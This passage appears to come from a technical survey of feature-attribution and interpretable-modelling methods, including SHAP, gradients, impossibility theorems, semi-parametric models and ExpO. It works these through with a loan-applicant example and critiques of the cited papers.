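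When an input has hundreds of words or patches, the analyst can run only a sample of the possible copies. This took under three seconds on a laptop for 5,000 copies and a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image network. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and identifies sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook.

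### Shapley attribution

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. To explain a model, an analyst treats the features as players and the output as the payoff. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

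where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the features in S. The factorials average these additions over every order in which the features could arrive.

For the applicant's file, absent features are set to a baseline of zero. Savings add 2 regardless of when they are added. Income adds 1 if years have already been added and 0 otherwise, because the product of income and years is zero when either is zero. Years come before income in three of the six possible orders, so income gets an average of 0.5, and years get 0.5 by the same reasoning. The attribution is (2, 0.5, 0.5).

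These numbers sum to 3, which is the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Shapley values always obey this rule, which different authors call local accuracy, efficiency or completeness. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties. The first is that absent features get zero. The second is that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The LIME surrogate above violates local accuracy because it gives the applicant's own file 2.96 instead of 3.

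Lundberg and Lee named their approach SHAP and showed that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if the analyst drops the complexity penalty and weights the copies in one particular way. With ten features, a copy that keeps or loses a single feature counts 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. The full file and the baseline get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both. This method, Kernel SHAP, makes the calculation practical because it can work from a sample of the feature combinations. An exact calculation has to cover all of them, and 30 features have about a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to exist for all models.

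Most models can't run with a feature missing, so a substitute value has to be supplied. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes three common ways to do this: drawing values at random, drawing values that tend to occur with the remaining features, and following the causal relations in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that such choices lead to very different attributions, which in their view makes the uniqueness result meaningless. Some versions credit features that the model never uses. Suppose the applicant's file also lists her savings in a second currency, and the network ignores that entry. If the analyst substitutes values that fit the remaining entries, each savings entry can be inferred from the other, so the two share the credit equally and the original entry's credit drops from 2 to 1. Sundararajan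 and Najmi propose a version with fixed baseline values, as in the example above, and prove a uniqueness result for it.

The baseline can even change which feature counts as the main reason. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The lender's original formula was s = 0.90 − 0.05·L − 0.40·D, and the applicant had two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5. If the lender compares her with an average applicant who has one late payment and a debt ratio of 0.3, her late payments get −0.05 and her debt ratio gets −0.08. If it compares her with typical successful applicants, who might have no late payments and a debt ratio of 0.4, her late payments get −0.10 and her debt ratio gets −0.04. Both attributions are correct, but a lender that must state its principal reason would name her debt ratio under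 the first baseline and her late payments under the second.

### Gradient times input

A gradient lists how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes slightly. For f = 2·x₁ + x₂·x₃, the gradient is (2, x₃, x₂). The applicant's features all equal 1, so the applicant's gradient is (2, 1, 1). Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives (2, 1, 1) again, which sums to 4, although the output is 3.

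The excess arises because the sum counts the same point twice. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In this example the estimate is exact for each feature taken alone. Setting the applicant's income to zero would lower her score by 1, to 2, and so would setting her years to zero. Setting both to zero would also lower it by only 1.

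Each attribution therefore accurately answers a reasonable question. If she wants to divide all 3 of her points among the three facts, income and years should get half a point each because they have identical roles. If she is about to lose her income and wants to know how much that would change her score, the answer is 1 point, and a letter that said 0.5 would mislead her. Studying the network further would not settle which attribution is right, because its formula is already known and both attributions follow from it.

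Gradients can also miss an effect entirely, because many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. *Not Just a Black Box* describes a small network where such a unit is inactive and both gradients are zero, even though the unit's inactivity affects the output. It proposes DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Integrated gradients, also a common alternative, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the slopes for income and years rise steadily from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, so this method gives the same attributions as Shapley, (2, 0.5, 0.5).

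*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows how far such methods can differ. It covers attributions that sum to the difference from a baseline, give zero to any feature without effect, and add up when models add up. For a smooth model, every such attribution equals the gradient times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model. If similar models also receive similar attributions, the model's curvature limits the remainder's size. In the applicant's case, the two methods differ by half a point on income and half a point on years, entirely because of the product.

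### The methods as approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear surrogate to the model in some neighbourhood of the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. The table shows six of them applied to the applicant's file.

| Method | How it varies the input | What it matches | Result |
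|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes | Slopes | (2, 1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | Shrinks the whole input very slightly | Slopes | (2, 1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | Shrinks the whole input by any factor from 1 to 0 | Slopes | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | Removes one feature at a time | Outputs | (2, 1, 1) |
| LIME, with the weights used above | Removes combinations, favouring small ones | Outputs | (2, 0.8, 0.8) |
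| Kernel SHAP | Removes combinations, with Shapley weights | Outputs | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |

They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of that type could achieve. They proved it by finding an input where the explanation does badly and building a neighbourhood around it. The theorem gives little information about how often a user will meet such an input, but it implies that no explanation is best for people who haven't specified which inputs they care about.

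To choose between methods, Han and colleagues suggest checking whether an explanation recovers the model when the model is itself linear. On data about life expectancy and home loans, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) recovered the weights of linear models. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. For continuous data, they recommend gradients, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. They limit feature-removal methods to yes-or-no data, partly because a method that compares the outputs only at a feature's actual value and at zero cannot detect rises and falls in between.

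The check isn't entirely neutral. For the lender's formula, the weights are −0.05 and −0.40, while the weights times the applicant's inputs are −0.10 and −0.20. The first weight shows how much one more late payment would lower the formula's output, while the products show how much her record has already lowered it, which a letter explaining a refusal might well need to include. Han and colleagues also found that the winning method depended on whether they tested the explanations by zeroing features or by adding noise, so anyone who scores attributions has to make the same choice.

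### The impossibility theorems

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing when used to answer this question.

A feature's attribution may not show how a small change in that feature would affect the output. The models f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² each have one feature, and both output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 for an applicant with x = 1. A *complete* method is one whose attributions, like Shapley values, sum to the difference between these two outputs, so it must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and reduces the second's.

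Other features don't help if the method is linear as well as complete. In this paper, linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem takes a user with two hypotheses about what happens when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value, for instance that the output rises or that it falls. She sees only the attribution and may use any rule to decide, including a random one. Her *specificity* is her chance of rightly keeping the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which it holds. Her *sensitivity* is her chance of rightly rejecting it, in the worst case over all models for which the second holds. For every complete and linear method,

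specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both and already reaches this limit.

The result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models contains every function that behaves in a given way near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. Han and colleagues had shown that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, while Bilodeau and colleagues show that it fails in the neighbourhood of the input the user wants to understand.

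Training may seldom produce worst-case models like 3x − 2x², so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in the model's output with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

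These poor results may be partly due to how Bilodeau and colleagues interpreted the attributions. To decide whether raising a feature would raise the output, they checked whether its attribution exceeded a threshold. But under the lender's formula, an applicant with no late payments, where the average is one, gets an attribution of +0.05 for her record, even though more late payments would lower her score. On a linear model, the sign of a SHAP value gives the correct direction only when the feature's value is above average. A careful reader could recover the weight by dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from the average. The same problem may explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with the average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum, since nobody is below the minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that reads attributions in this naive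 way, so the experiment is a fair test of practice. The theorem covers every possible way of reading the attributions, so it doesn't depend on this one.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, as that division shows, or to questions about sufficiently small changes, which the gradient answers reliably. A user who can run the model can also test her question directly, without an attribution. By the paper's formula, if the output can't change faster than the feature does, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting that a change of up to 5% in one feature moves the output by 1%. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 trials. This fits the original case for post-hoc explanation fairly well, since users can still query the model where attributions fail.

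### Attempts to get round the theorems

Later researchers disagree about which axiom to give up. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop both completeness and the rule that features without effect get zero. They define attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build other models from those functions. In one version, a feature's attribution is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. If each feature ranged evenly from 0 to 1, the applicant would get (2.25, 1.5, 1.5). A feature that the network ignored would get 1.25, which is hard to explain to her.

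*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) attributes the problem to linearity instead, because it allows very different functions to share the same Shapley values. For instance, 2·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ gives the applicant (2, 0.5, 0.5), as the original network does, but losing her income would now lower the output by half a point instead of a whole point. The paper proves that changing a function can change which order of adding features raises the output fastest, even when every Shapley value stays the same.

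*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to all its scores changes nothing it computes, so only comparisons between scores are meaningful. The theorem's proof of failure therefore does not apply to it, but the method could still fail.

Another option is to attribute the output to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. If the bank treats income and years as one item, savings get 2, the pair gets 1, and removing the pair lowers the output by exactly 1. The two attributions no longer conflict, but the applicant doesn't learn how her income alone affected the output.

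Correlated features cause a further problem when a bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature against every other. Suppose one network relies on late payments over 12 months and an equally accurate one relies on late payments over 24 months. If the bank replaces one with the other, a faithful ranking changes, and a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them. The core proof has been checked by computer. The paper suggests averaging attributions over many models and accepting ties within a correlated group, but such an average describes the whole collection of models rather than the particular network that refused the applicant.

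Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, go beyond complete and linear methods. They start with the set of models a user considers possible, given what she knows about the model and its output for her. An explanation is *informative* if it makes this set less complex, where complexity is how well the models in it can fit random labels. An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it doesn't rule out any of the models in the set.

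If the user knows that the model is linear, she can identify the exact linear function from the gradient. If she knows only that it is differentiable, the gradient is uninformative, because a function can have any slope at her input and still do almost anything elsewhere. Even tiny, steep ripples on a nearly straight line are enough to make the gradient uninformative. Bilodeau and colleagues found that gradients are reliable for small changes, which is compatible with this result because a gradient can be correct at one point without revealing anything about the rest of the function. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

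The result depends heavily on what the user knows beforehand. An auditor who has already run a network on 10,000 files knows much more than that it is differentiable, but an applicant with a single letter does not. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the model is, or vouch that an explanation holds across a region of inputs. The bank's letter would also have to state how far the applicant's savings, income or years in her job could change before the explanation stopped applying.

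## Semi-parametric models with a readable part and an unrestricted remainder

"Semi-parametric" has an exact meaning in statistics, but no standard explanation metric has that name. A set of assumptions about data is parametric if it fixes the form of the function and leaves only a finite list of numbers unknown, such as the constant and two weights in the lender's formula. It is non-parametric if it leaves the form of the function open. Semi-parametric assumptions leave most of the function open but give a fixed role to a few numbers, which the analyst wants to estimate.

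Using such a model as an explanation is a compromise. People read the few numbers, and an unrestricted function, the remainder, supplies whatever else an accurate prediction needs. The bank might adopt

s = 0.90 − 0.05·L − 0.40·D + r(W)

where W stands for 200 other fields in a credit bureau's file and r is whatever function of them best fits past loans. As long as r doesn't use L, each late payment costs 0.05 for every applicant, so the bank's letter needs no warning about where that explanation stops applying. The refused applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5 might get r = −0.02 and a score of 0.58. She can work out what one fewer late payment would do for her, and only 0.02 of her score is a mystery.

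A second applicant has no late payments and a debt ratio of 0.2, which gives him 0.82 before the remainder. If r = −0.25 for his file, he scores 0.57 and the bank refuses him too. The readable part is still exactly right about him, but it contains no reason for the refusal. (Accounts of the computation inside language models often have an error term as well, but that covers what a description misses, whereas r is a working part of the bank's model.)

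### A risk score with a remainder

Heart surgeons already have readable scores. The Parsonnet score adds up points for facts such as diabetes, age and earlier operations to predict deaths after surgery, and researchers have also used it to predict how long patients will stay in intensive care. Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, consider such scores an oversimplification, because many more facts affect the outcome. They keep a simple score and add a remainder to it:

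Y = h(X_int; ψ) + r(X_uintᵀγ) + ε

Y is the outcome, such as hours in intensive care. X_int is a short list of features that people are used to interpreting, and h is a simple function of them, usually a weighted sum with weights ψ. X_uint is a longer list of features that nobody will try to interpret. The noise ε averages to zero for every combination of features.

The matrix γ condenses the long list of features before it is passed to r. If X_uint has p features, X_uintᵀγ is a set of d weighted sums of them, with d smaller than p. This step is a *projection*, and it makes r much easier to learn, because learning a function of one or two numbers takes far less data than learning a function of 200. The function r can have any shape, but it must give the same value for two patients whose weighted sums are equal. Sani and colleagues choose d by resampling the data repeatedly and looking for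 the number of sums that comes out most consistently.

### Why the remainder must not see the readable features

Suppose that the amount a borrower repays is Y = 2X + 3Z, where X is her savings and Z her income, both measured from the average in suitable units. An analyst decides to read the coefficient on savings and leave the rest to a remainder r. If r may use savings as well as income, then

2X + r = X + (r + X)

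and the right-hand side is also a coefficient on savings plus a remainder. The two versions give the same output for every borrower, so no amount of data could favour a coefficient of 2 over a coefficient of 1, or of −7. Each version would also pass any test of fidelity. The coefficient means nothing until someone restricts the remainder, a difficulty that statisticians call an *identification* problem.

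Sani and colleagues avoid it by giving h and r separate lists of features. This is necessary but not always enough, because r may be able to compute X from its own features. If X is the number of late payments in the past year and W contains a month-by-month payment history, r can compute X from W, and the −0.05 is again arbitrary.

The readable feature has to vary among people who have the same inputs to the remainder. Let savings be X = Z + u, where Z is income and u is the part of savings that income doesn't predict. Z and u are independent, and each has variance 1. The coefficient on savings can be estimated only from the variation in u. If the variance of u were 0.01 instead of 1, the same noise in repayment would make the standard error ten times larger, and the analyst would need a hundred times as many borrowers to get the same precision.

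### Residual-on-residual regression

A plain regression of repayment on savings overstates the effect of savings here. The covariance of X and Y is 2·2 + 3·1 = 7 and the variance of X is 2, so the slope is 3.5. Savers tend to have higher incomes, so the slope includes some of the effect of income on repayment.

A model of the form Y = βX + r(Z) + ε is *partially linear*, and there is a simple way to recover β without knowing the shape of r.

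1. Predict Y from Z as well as possible, by any method. Since 2X + 3Z = 5Z + 2u, the best prediction is 5Z, which leaves a residual of 2u.
2. Predict X from Z as well as possible. The best prediction is Z, which leaves u.
3. Regress the first set of residuals on the second. The slope is 2.

The flexible predictions in steps 1 and 2 can come from a neural network or a thousand decision trees. These models don't have to be readable, because they serve only to remove what income explains.

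Sani and colleagues derive a more general version from *influence functions*, which describe how far a single observation moves an estimate. Write W for the weighted sums X_uintᵀγ. They show that every well-behaved estimator of ψ and γ in their model solves an equation of the form

average of [ A − E(A | W) ] × [ Y − h − r(W) ] = 0

where A is a function of the features that the analyst chooses and E(A | W) is its expected value given W. If A is X_int, h is a weighted sum, and r(W) is the expected outcome given W minus the expected value of h given W, then the equation reduces to the three steps above. Some choices of A give more precise estimates than others. Sani and colleagues left the best one to later work and used simple functions such as the features themselves and their squares.

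Estimators of this kind are *doubly robust*, meaning that they converge on the right answer if either of their two auxiliary predictions, E(A | W) and r(W), is correct. If r is correct, the second bracket averages to zero for every combination of features, so errors in the first bracket don't matter. If E(A | W) is correct, the first bracket averages to zero at each value of W, and any error in r cancels because it depends only on W. The table shows the calculation for savings and income.

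| Analyst's prediction of X from Z | Analyst's remainder r | Estimated coefficient on X |
|---|---|---|
| Z (correct) | 3Z (correct) | 2 |
| Z (correct) | 0 (wrong) | 2 |
| 0 (wrong) | 3Z (correct) | 2 |
| 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 3.5 |
| 0.9·Z (10% too low) | 2.7·Z (10% too low) | about 2.03 |

In the last row, both predictions are slightly wrong, as they always are in practice, but their errors multiply, so two errors of 10% become an error of little more than 1%. An analyst can therefore use machine learning methods that converge slowly for the auxiliary predictions and still get an estimate of ψ whose error halves each time the amount of data quadruples.

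The guarantee holds only if h is correctly specified. Suppose the slope on savings is 1 for half of the borrowers and 3 for the other half, depending on their incomes. The average slope is 2. But if u has variance 1 in the first half and 4 in the second, residual-on-residual regression gives (1·1 + 3·4)/5 = 2.6, because it gives more weight to people whose savings are harder to predict. The remainder can't correct this, since savings is not one of its inputs. Correct specification is hard to ensure when h is chosen to be readable. A bank would choose a weighted sum because applicants can follow it, and that is not evidence that repayment depends on a weighted sum.

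### How well the combination predicts

Sani and colleagues compared their model with a linear regression and an additive model in simulations with 2,000 observations and 50 replicates per setting. In the simplest setting, two readable features had a linear effect, and six others affected the outcome through the squares of two weighted sums. Their model's average error was 1.72, compared with 6.06 for the linear model and 5.03 for the additive one, where noise alone accounts for an error of 1. The additive model does badly because the square of a sum contains products of different features, which single-feature curves cannot reproduce.

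The additive model won one of the eight comparisons, by 10.1 to 11.0, in a setting with entangled features and noise that varied from case to case, but results there varied so much between replicates that the difference means little. The paper's text attributes the win to a different setting, where its table shows the additive model narrowly behind. All eight settings used data generated from the model's own equation, with h exactly linear, so the simulations don't test what happens when the condition on h fails.

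The medical application used records of 5,665 heart surgery patients at one hospital, excluding the longest 2.5% of stays. Nine features from the Parsonnet score went into h and ten others into the remainder, including blood products used and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). With d = 1, the remainder was a curve over a single weighted sum. On 849 held-out patients, the model's typical error was 53.7 hours, compared with 54.6 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees), 55.9 for linear regression and 56.5 for an additive model.

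This is about 4% better than linear regression, but no margin of error is given. On a separate validation set of 851 patients, the two were nearly equal, at 57.79 and 57.81 hours, and the random forest beat both. The remainder also used facts that a doctor wouldn't have at admission, such as whether the patient later returned to intensive care. It improved predictions most for very short and very long stays. Near the median, it didn't improve them or made them slightly worse.

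Sani and colleagues report that the readable coefficients stayed close to those of a linear regression. Emergency status, for example, adds 12.4 hours in their model and 12.8 in the regression. But this is partly because their fitting procedure starts each coefficient at a value from a linear regression and keeps it within a margin δ of that value, which they set to 0.05. If the equation's true solution lies outside that margin, the procedure can't reach it, and the guarantee of double robustness no longer applies. The one striking disagreement is over hypertension, which adds 1.8 hours in their model and subtracts 1.9 in the regression. The margin doesn't allow a difference that large, so one of the signs is probably a misprint.

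The coefficient for dialysis is −22.6 hours, which seems to mean that patients on dialysis leave intensive care almost a day sooner. It may be negative because the remainder, r, contains creatinine, which is high in patients whose kidneys have failed. The coefficient would then compare dialysis patients with others whose blood tests look just as bad. A doctor who reads h without knowing what is in r could easily misinterpret the coefficient, even though h is meant to be the readable part of the model.

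### How much of the prediction is readable

If people are to rely on the readable part, they will want to know how much of the prediction it accounts for. This turns out to have no single answer, even when everyone knows the whole function. In the example of savings and income, the variance of Y = 2X + 3Z is

29 = 8 + 9 + 12

where 8 comes from savings (2²·2), 9 from income (3²·1) and 12 from the fact that the two rise together (2·2·3·1). If savings are the readable part and income is the remainder, the 12 belongs to both.

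| What counts as the readable part's share | Amount out of 29 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What savings add to a prediction that already uses income | 4 | 14% |
| The 8 alone | 8 | 28% |
| The 8 and half of the 12 | 14 | 48% |
| The 8 and all of the 12 | 20 | 69% |
| The best prediction from savings alone | 24.5 | 84% |

The shares agree only when the readable part and the remainder are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of loan applicants or patients.

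Wang, Yang and colleagues propose a metric for this share in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021). Their model predicts with a sum of curves, one per feature, plus a black box κ(x) for the interactions between features. In their illustration, the model predicts an income of $140,000 from a person's doctorate, subject and state, and the black box adds $10,000 for the combination. Training alternates between adjusting the curves with the black box held fixed and adding a small decision tree to the black box to fit what is still unexplained. It penalises the size of each part, whereas some other methods penalise poor explanations directly.

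The metric is the *π-score*, the proportion of the outcome's variance that the curves explain (R²) divided by the proportion that the whole model explains. For 2X + 3Z with savings as the readable part, the π-score is 69%. If the remainder may also use savings, as κ may use every feature in PIE, the same function can be written as 3.5X + (3Z − 1.5X), which has a π-score of 84%. The score rises even though the outputs are the same and the coefficient on savings has moved from 2 to the biased 3.5. Someone who used the π-score to choose between the two versions would pick the one that is wrong about savings.

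By definition, κ holds only what can't be divided among single features, but in training only the penalties push it that way. In Wang and colleagues' results on "gridp", a dataset with 10,000 cases and 13 features, the whole model left 4.5% of the variance unexplained and had a π-score of 0.822. When they chose among versions whose curves covered at most eight features, the whole model still left 4.5% unexplained, but the π-score fell to 0.331 because the black box now fitted the effects that the missing curves would have captured. They describe this as a trade-off between a short readable part and a high score. On crime data the score rose instead, from 0.235 to 0.485, but it varied so widely between test splits that neither figure is reliable.

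PIE predicted nearly as well as XGBoost, a leading black box, on most of eight datasets, but on one about blogs it left 49% of the variance unexplained, compared with XGBoost's 37%. On a dataset about energy use, PIE left 45% unexplained and an additive model left 83%, but PIE's π-score was only 0.196, so most of its accuracy came from the unreadable part. Wang and colleagues suggest that users who want full transparency could discard the black box and keep only the curves. On six of the eight datasets, the curves alone were not much worse than an additive model trained by itself. On the crime data, however, they left 78% unexplained, compared with 9% for the additive model.

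They also asked 57 students to rate how easy several models were to understand. A version of PIE whose black box supplied 10% of the prediction was rated almost as easy as a linear model with seven features and easier than one with 14. When the black box supplied 40%, ratings fell, and some students called the model vague and less trustworthy. The survey did not test whether the students had understood the models. Still, their unease at 40% seems reasonable, and a bank using this kind of model could tell each applicant how much of her prediction came from the black box.

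### Coefficients fixed by a constraint

Another way to make a coefficient meaningful is to let the remainder use every feature but force it to vanish at a chosen point. Xu, Negri and Roth (2026), in *NIMO*, combine a linear model with a neural network in this way. Xu and colleagues standardise every feature, so that 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and predict with

f(x) = β₀ + Σ xⱼ·βⱼ·(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), where gⱼ(0) = 0

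The network's correction gⱼ depends on x₋ⱼ, all the features except xⱼ. The correction is constrained to be zero when every other feature is at its average, so βⱼ is exactly the slope of the output in xⱼ there. Shifting part of βⱼ into the network would break this constraint, so the coefficient is unique for a given function.

What it describes is narrow, though. Xu and colleagues write that xⱼ contributes only through its own linear term, but their formula for the slope has further terms, because xⱼ also enters the corrections to the other features. Their own test function shows how much these can matter:

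y = 3·x₁·(1 + tanh(10·x₂)) − 3·x₂·(1 + sin(−2·x₁)) + noise

The coefficient of x₁ is 3, which is the slope in x₁ at the average. With x₁ still at its average, the slope is about 9 when x₂ is half a standard deviation above its average and about −3 when x₂ is half a standard deviation below. A patient with the lower x₂ would be wrong to conclude from the coefficient that raising x₁ raises her risk. She would need the slope at her own values, which can be calculated from the model but differs between patients.

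Xu and colleagues trained NIMO on 200 samples from this function, and it recovered the coefficients. Its squared error was 0.17, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary neural network and 19.0 for Lasso, a linear regression that sets unhelpful weights to zero. With 50 features, the errors were 0.33 for NIMO, 13.7 for the neural network and 13.1 for Lasso. These tests favour NIMO because Xu and colleagues generated the data with formulas similar to its own. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, all the methods did about equally well, and on 506 records of Boston house prices, NIMO beat Lasso and matched the other non-linear methods.

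Do, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network-Based Partial-Linear Single-Index Models for Environmental Mixtures Analysis*, constrain the remainder more tightly. They study how a mixture of chemicals in the body relates to health, with the model

Y = g(β₁E₁ + … + β₈E₈) + γᵀC + ε

where the Es are eight exposures, C contains age, sex and ethnicity, and g is a curve learned by a neural network. Without further rules the βs would be arbitrary, because doubling all of them and stretching the curve to match would change nothing. Do and colleagues therefore require the squares of the βs to sum to 1, the first β to be positive, and the curve to pass through zero.

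Their unrestricted part takes a single number as its input, so it can be plotted. The βs are also easy to interpret. Every exposure acts through the same curve, so the ratios between βs hold everywhere. In their analysis of 800 American adults, α-tocopherol (a form of vitamin E) had a β of 0.526 and retinol (vitamin A) had a β of 0.220, so a change of one standard deviation in α-tocopherol goes with 2.4 times as large a change in blood fats as the same change in retinol. However, the model rules out most interactions, such as two chemicals that are harmful only in combination.

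In simulations with 50 datasets per setting, their network and an older method that fits g with splines (smooth curves joined from short pieces) both estimated the coefficients without noticeable bias. The network fit the curve better at its ends but estimated the coefficients less precisely. For an S-shaped curve and 2,000 observations, the network's estimate of one coefficient outside the curve varied three times as much between datasets as the spline method's.

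The choice of method also affected the results on real data. All eight exposures kept their signs, but their ranking by size changed. One form of vitamin E comes fifth with the network and second with splines in the paper's table, although Do and colleagues write that the ranking was identical. The coefficient for people of "other race", compared with white people, was 0.003 with the network and 0.409 with splines. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance could account for the difference. But a reader would conclude from the network analysis that this group's blood fat levels are about the same as white people's, and from the spline analysis that they are clearly raised, even though the readable part has the same form in both.

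### Whether the coefficient describes the model or the world

A bank that had data only on savings might fit a plain regression and score applicants by 3.5X. "One more unit of savings adds 3.5 to your score" would then be a perfectly faithful explanation of its decisions. Among borrowers with equal incomes, however, one more unit of savings goes with only 2 more in repayments. An auditor who ran a residual-on-residual regression on the repayment records would find that 2, but she would be wrong to report it as the weight the bank gives to savings.

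She could get the bank's figure from the same procedure by replacing the repayments with the bank's scores. Predicting 3.5X from income leaves a residual of 3.5u, so the slope is 3.5. The parameter describes the model when the analyst uses the model's scores as the outcome, and the world when she uses real outcomes.

The semi-parametric models above estimate their coefficients from real outcomes and then use them to predict. The coefficients describe the finished model exactly, even if they are poor estimates of the real relationship. Confidence intervals and double robustness concern only how well they estimate that relationship. An economist studying how late payments relate to default therefore needs a confidence interval for the −0.05 coefficient, but an applicant asking why the bank refused her does not, because the bank's formula uses exactly that number.

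Xu and colleagues move from describing the model to drawing a conclusion about house prices when they discuss the Boston data. Lasso gives noticeable weight to a controversial feature derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town, while NIMO gives it very little. They suggest that the feature may be irrelevant to the prediction and that its apparent importance is an artifact of linear models. The result shows that the feature matters little to NIMO, but it is weaker evidence about house prices, since other features may carry the same information and the conclusion depends on whether NIMO's form suits the data.

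Even a coefficient that correctly describes the world is not necessarily causal. Do and colleagues found that α-tocopherol, a form of vitamin E, has the strongest positive link with blood fats, which they attribute to the same particles carrying both through the blood. If so, giving up vitamin E would not lower blood fats. Similarly, the coefficient of 2 on savings compares borrowers with equal incomes. It would give the effect of saving more only if nothing else influenced both savings and repayment.

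Statisticians have also applied semi-parametric theory to feature importance, without assuming a readable part. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework for Inference on Algorithm-Agnostic Variable Importance*, define a feature's importance as how much better the best possible predictor does with all the features than the best possible predictor does without that one. This difference is the target parameter, and both predictors are nuisances of unrestricted form.

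Suppose repayment is Y = 2X + 3Z, where X is savings and Z is income. The best predictor with both features explains all the variance in Y. Without savings, the best predictor is 5Z, which explains 25 of the 29 units of variance, so savings have an importance of 4/29, or 14%. Without income, it is 3.5X, which explains 24.5, so income has an importance of 16%. The two figures sum to only 30%, although the features together predict repayment perfectly, because much of the information in each feature is also in the other. If the features were almost interchangeable, both would have an importance close to zero.

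To estimate the difference, an analyst trains one flexible model on all the features and another without the feature in question, then compares their accuracy on data not used to train either. Neither model will be the best possible predictor, but small errors in a nearly optimal predictor barely affect its accuracy, much as a small step from a hilltop barely changes one's height. This makes a valid confidence interval possible. The usual formula for the interval fails when the true importance is zero, so Williamson and colleagues estimate the two accuracies on separate samples to handle that case.

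This importance depends only on the population of borrowers, so it is the same for every bank with the same population, whatever models they use. If one bank scores applicants by income only, savings still have an importance of 14%, although changing an applicant's savings could not change her score. Williamson and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They want to know how much a feature could contribute to prediction, and its importance within one particular algorithm may misrepresent that. Their measure is the right one for a lender deciding which data to collect, but a refusal letter that cited it could give a reason that had played no part in the decision.

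## Training models to score well on explanation metrics

An analyst can measure how badly a linear surrogate fits the bank's network around an applicant, but can't improve the fit. The bank could improve it by training a different network. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, usually its prediction error on past cases, and the bank can add a penalty to that loss for being hard to explain. The penalty doesn't restrict the network's form, but the network learns a function that a simple explanation describes better.

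### ExpO

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, call this explanation-based optimisation, or ExpO. They train the network f to minimise

average over training cases of [ L(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ·R(f, xᵢ) ]

where L is the ordinary prediction loss, R is the penalty and γ sets how much the penalty counts. For each training case xᵢ, the computer works out R as follows.

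1. Draw m points at random around xᵢ. Plumb and colleagues rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and drew the points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5.
2. Run the network on each point.
3. Fit a linear surrogate to the outputs by least squares.
4. Take the surrogate's average squared error on those points as R.

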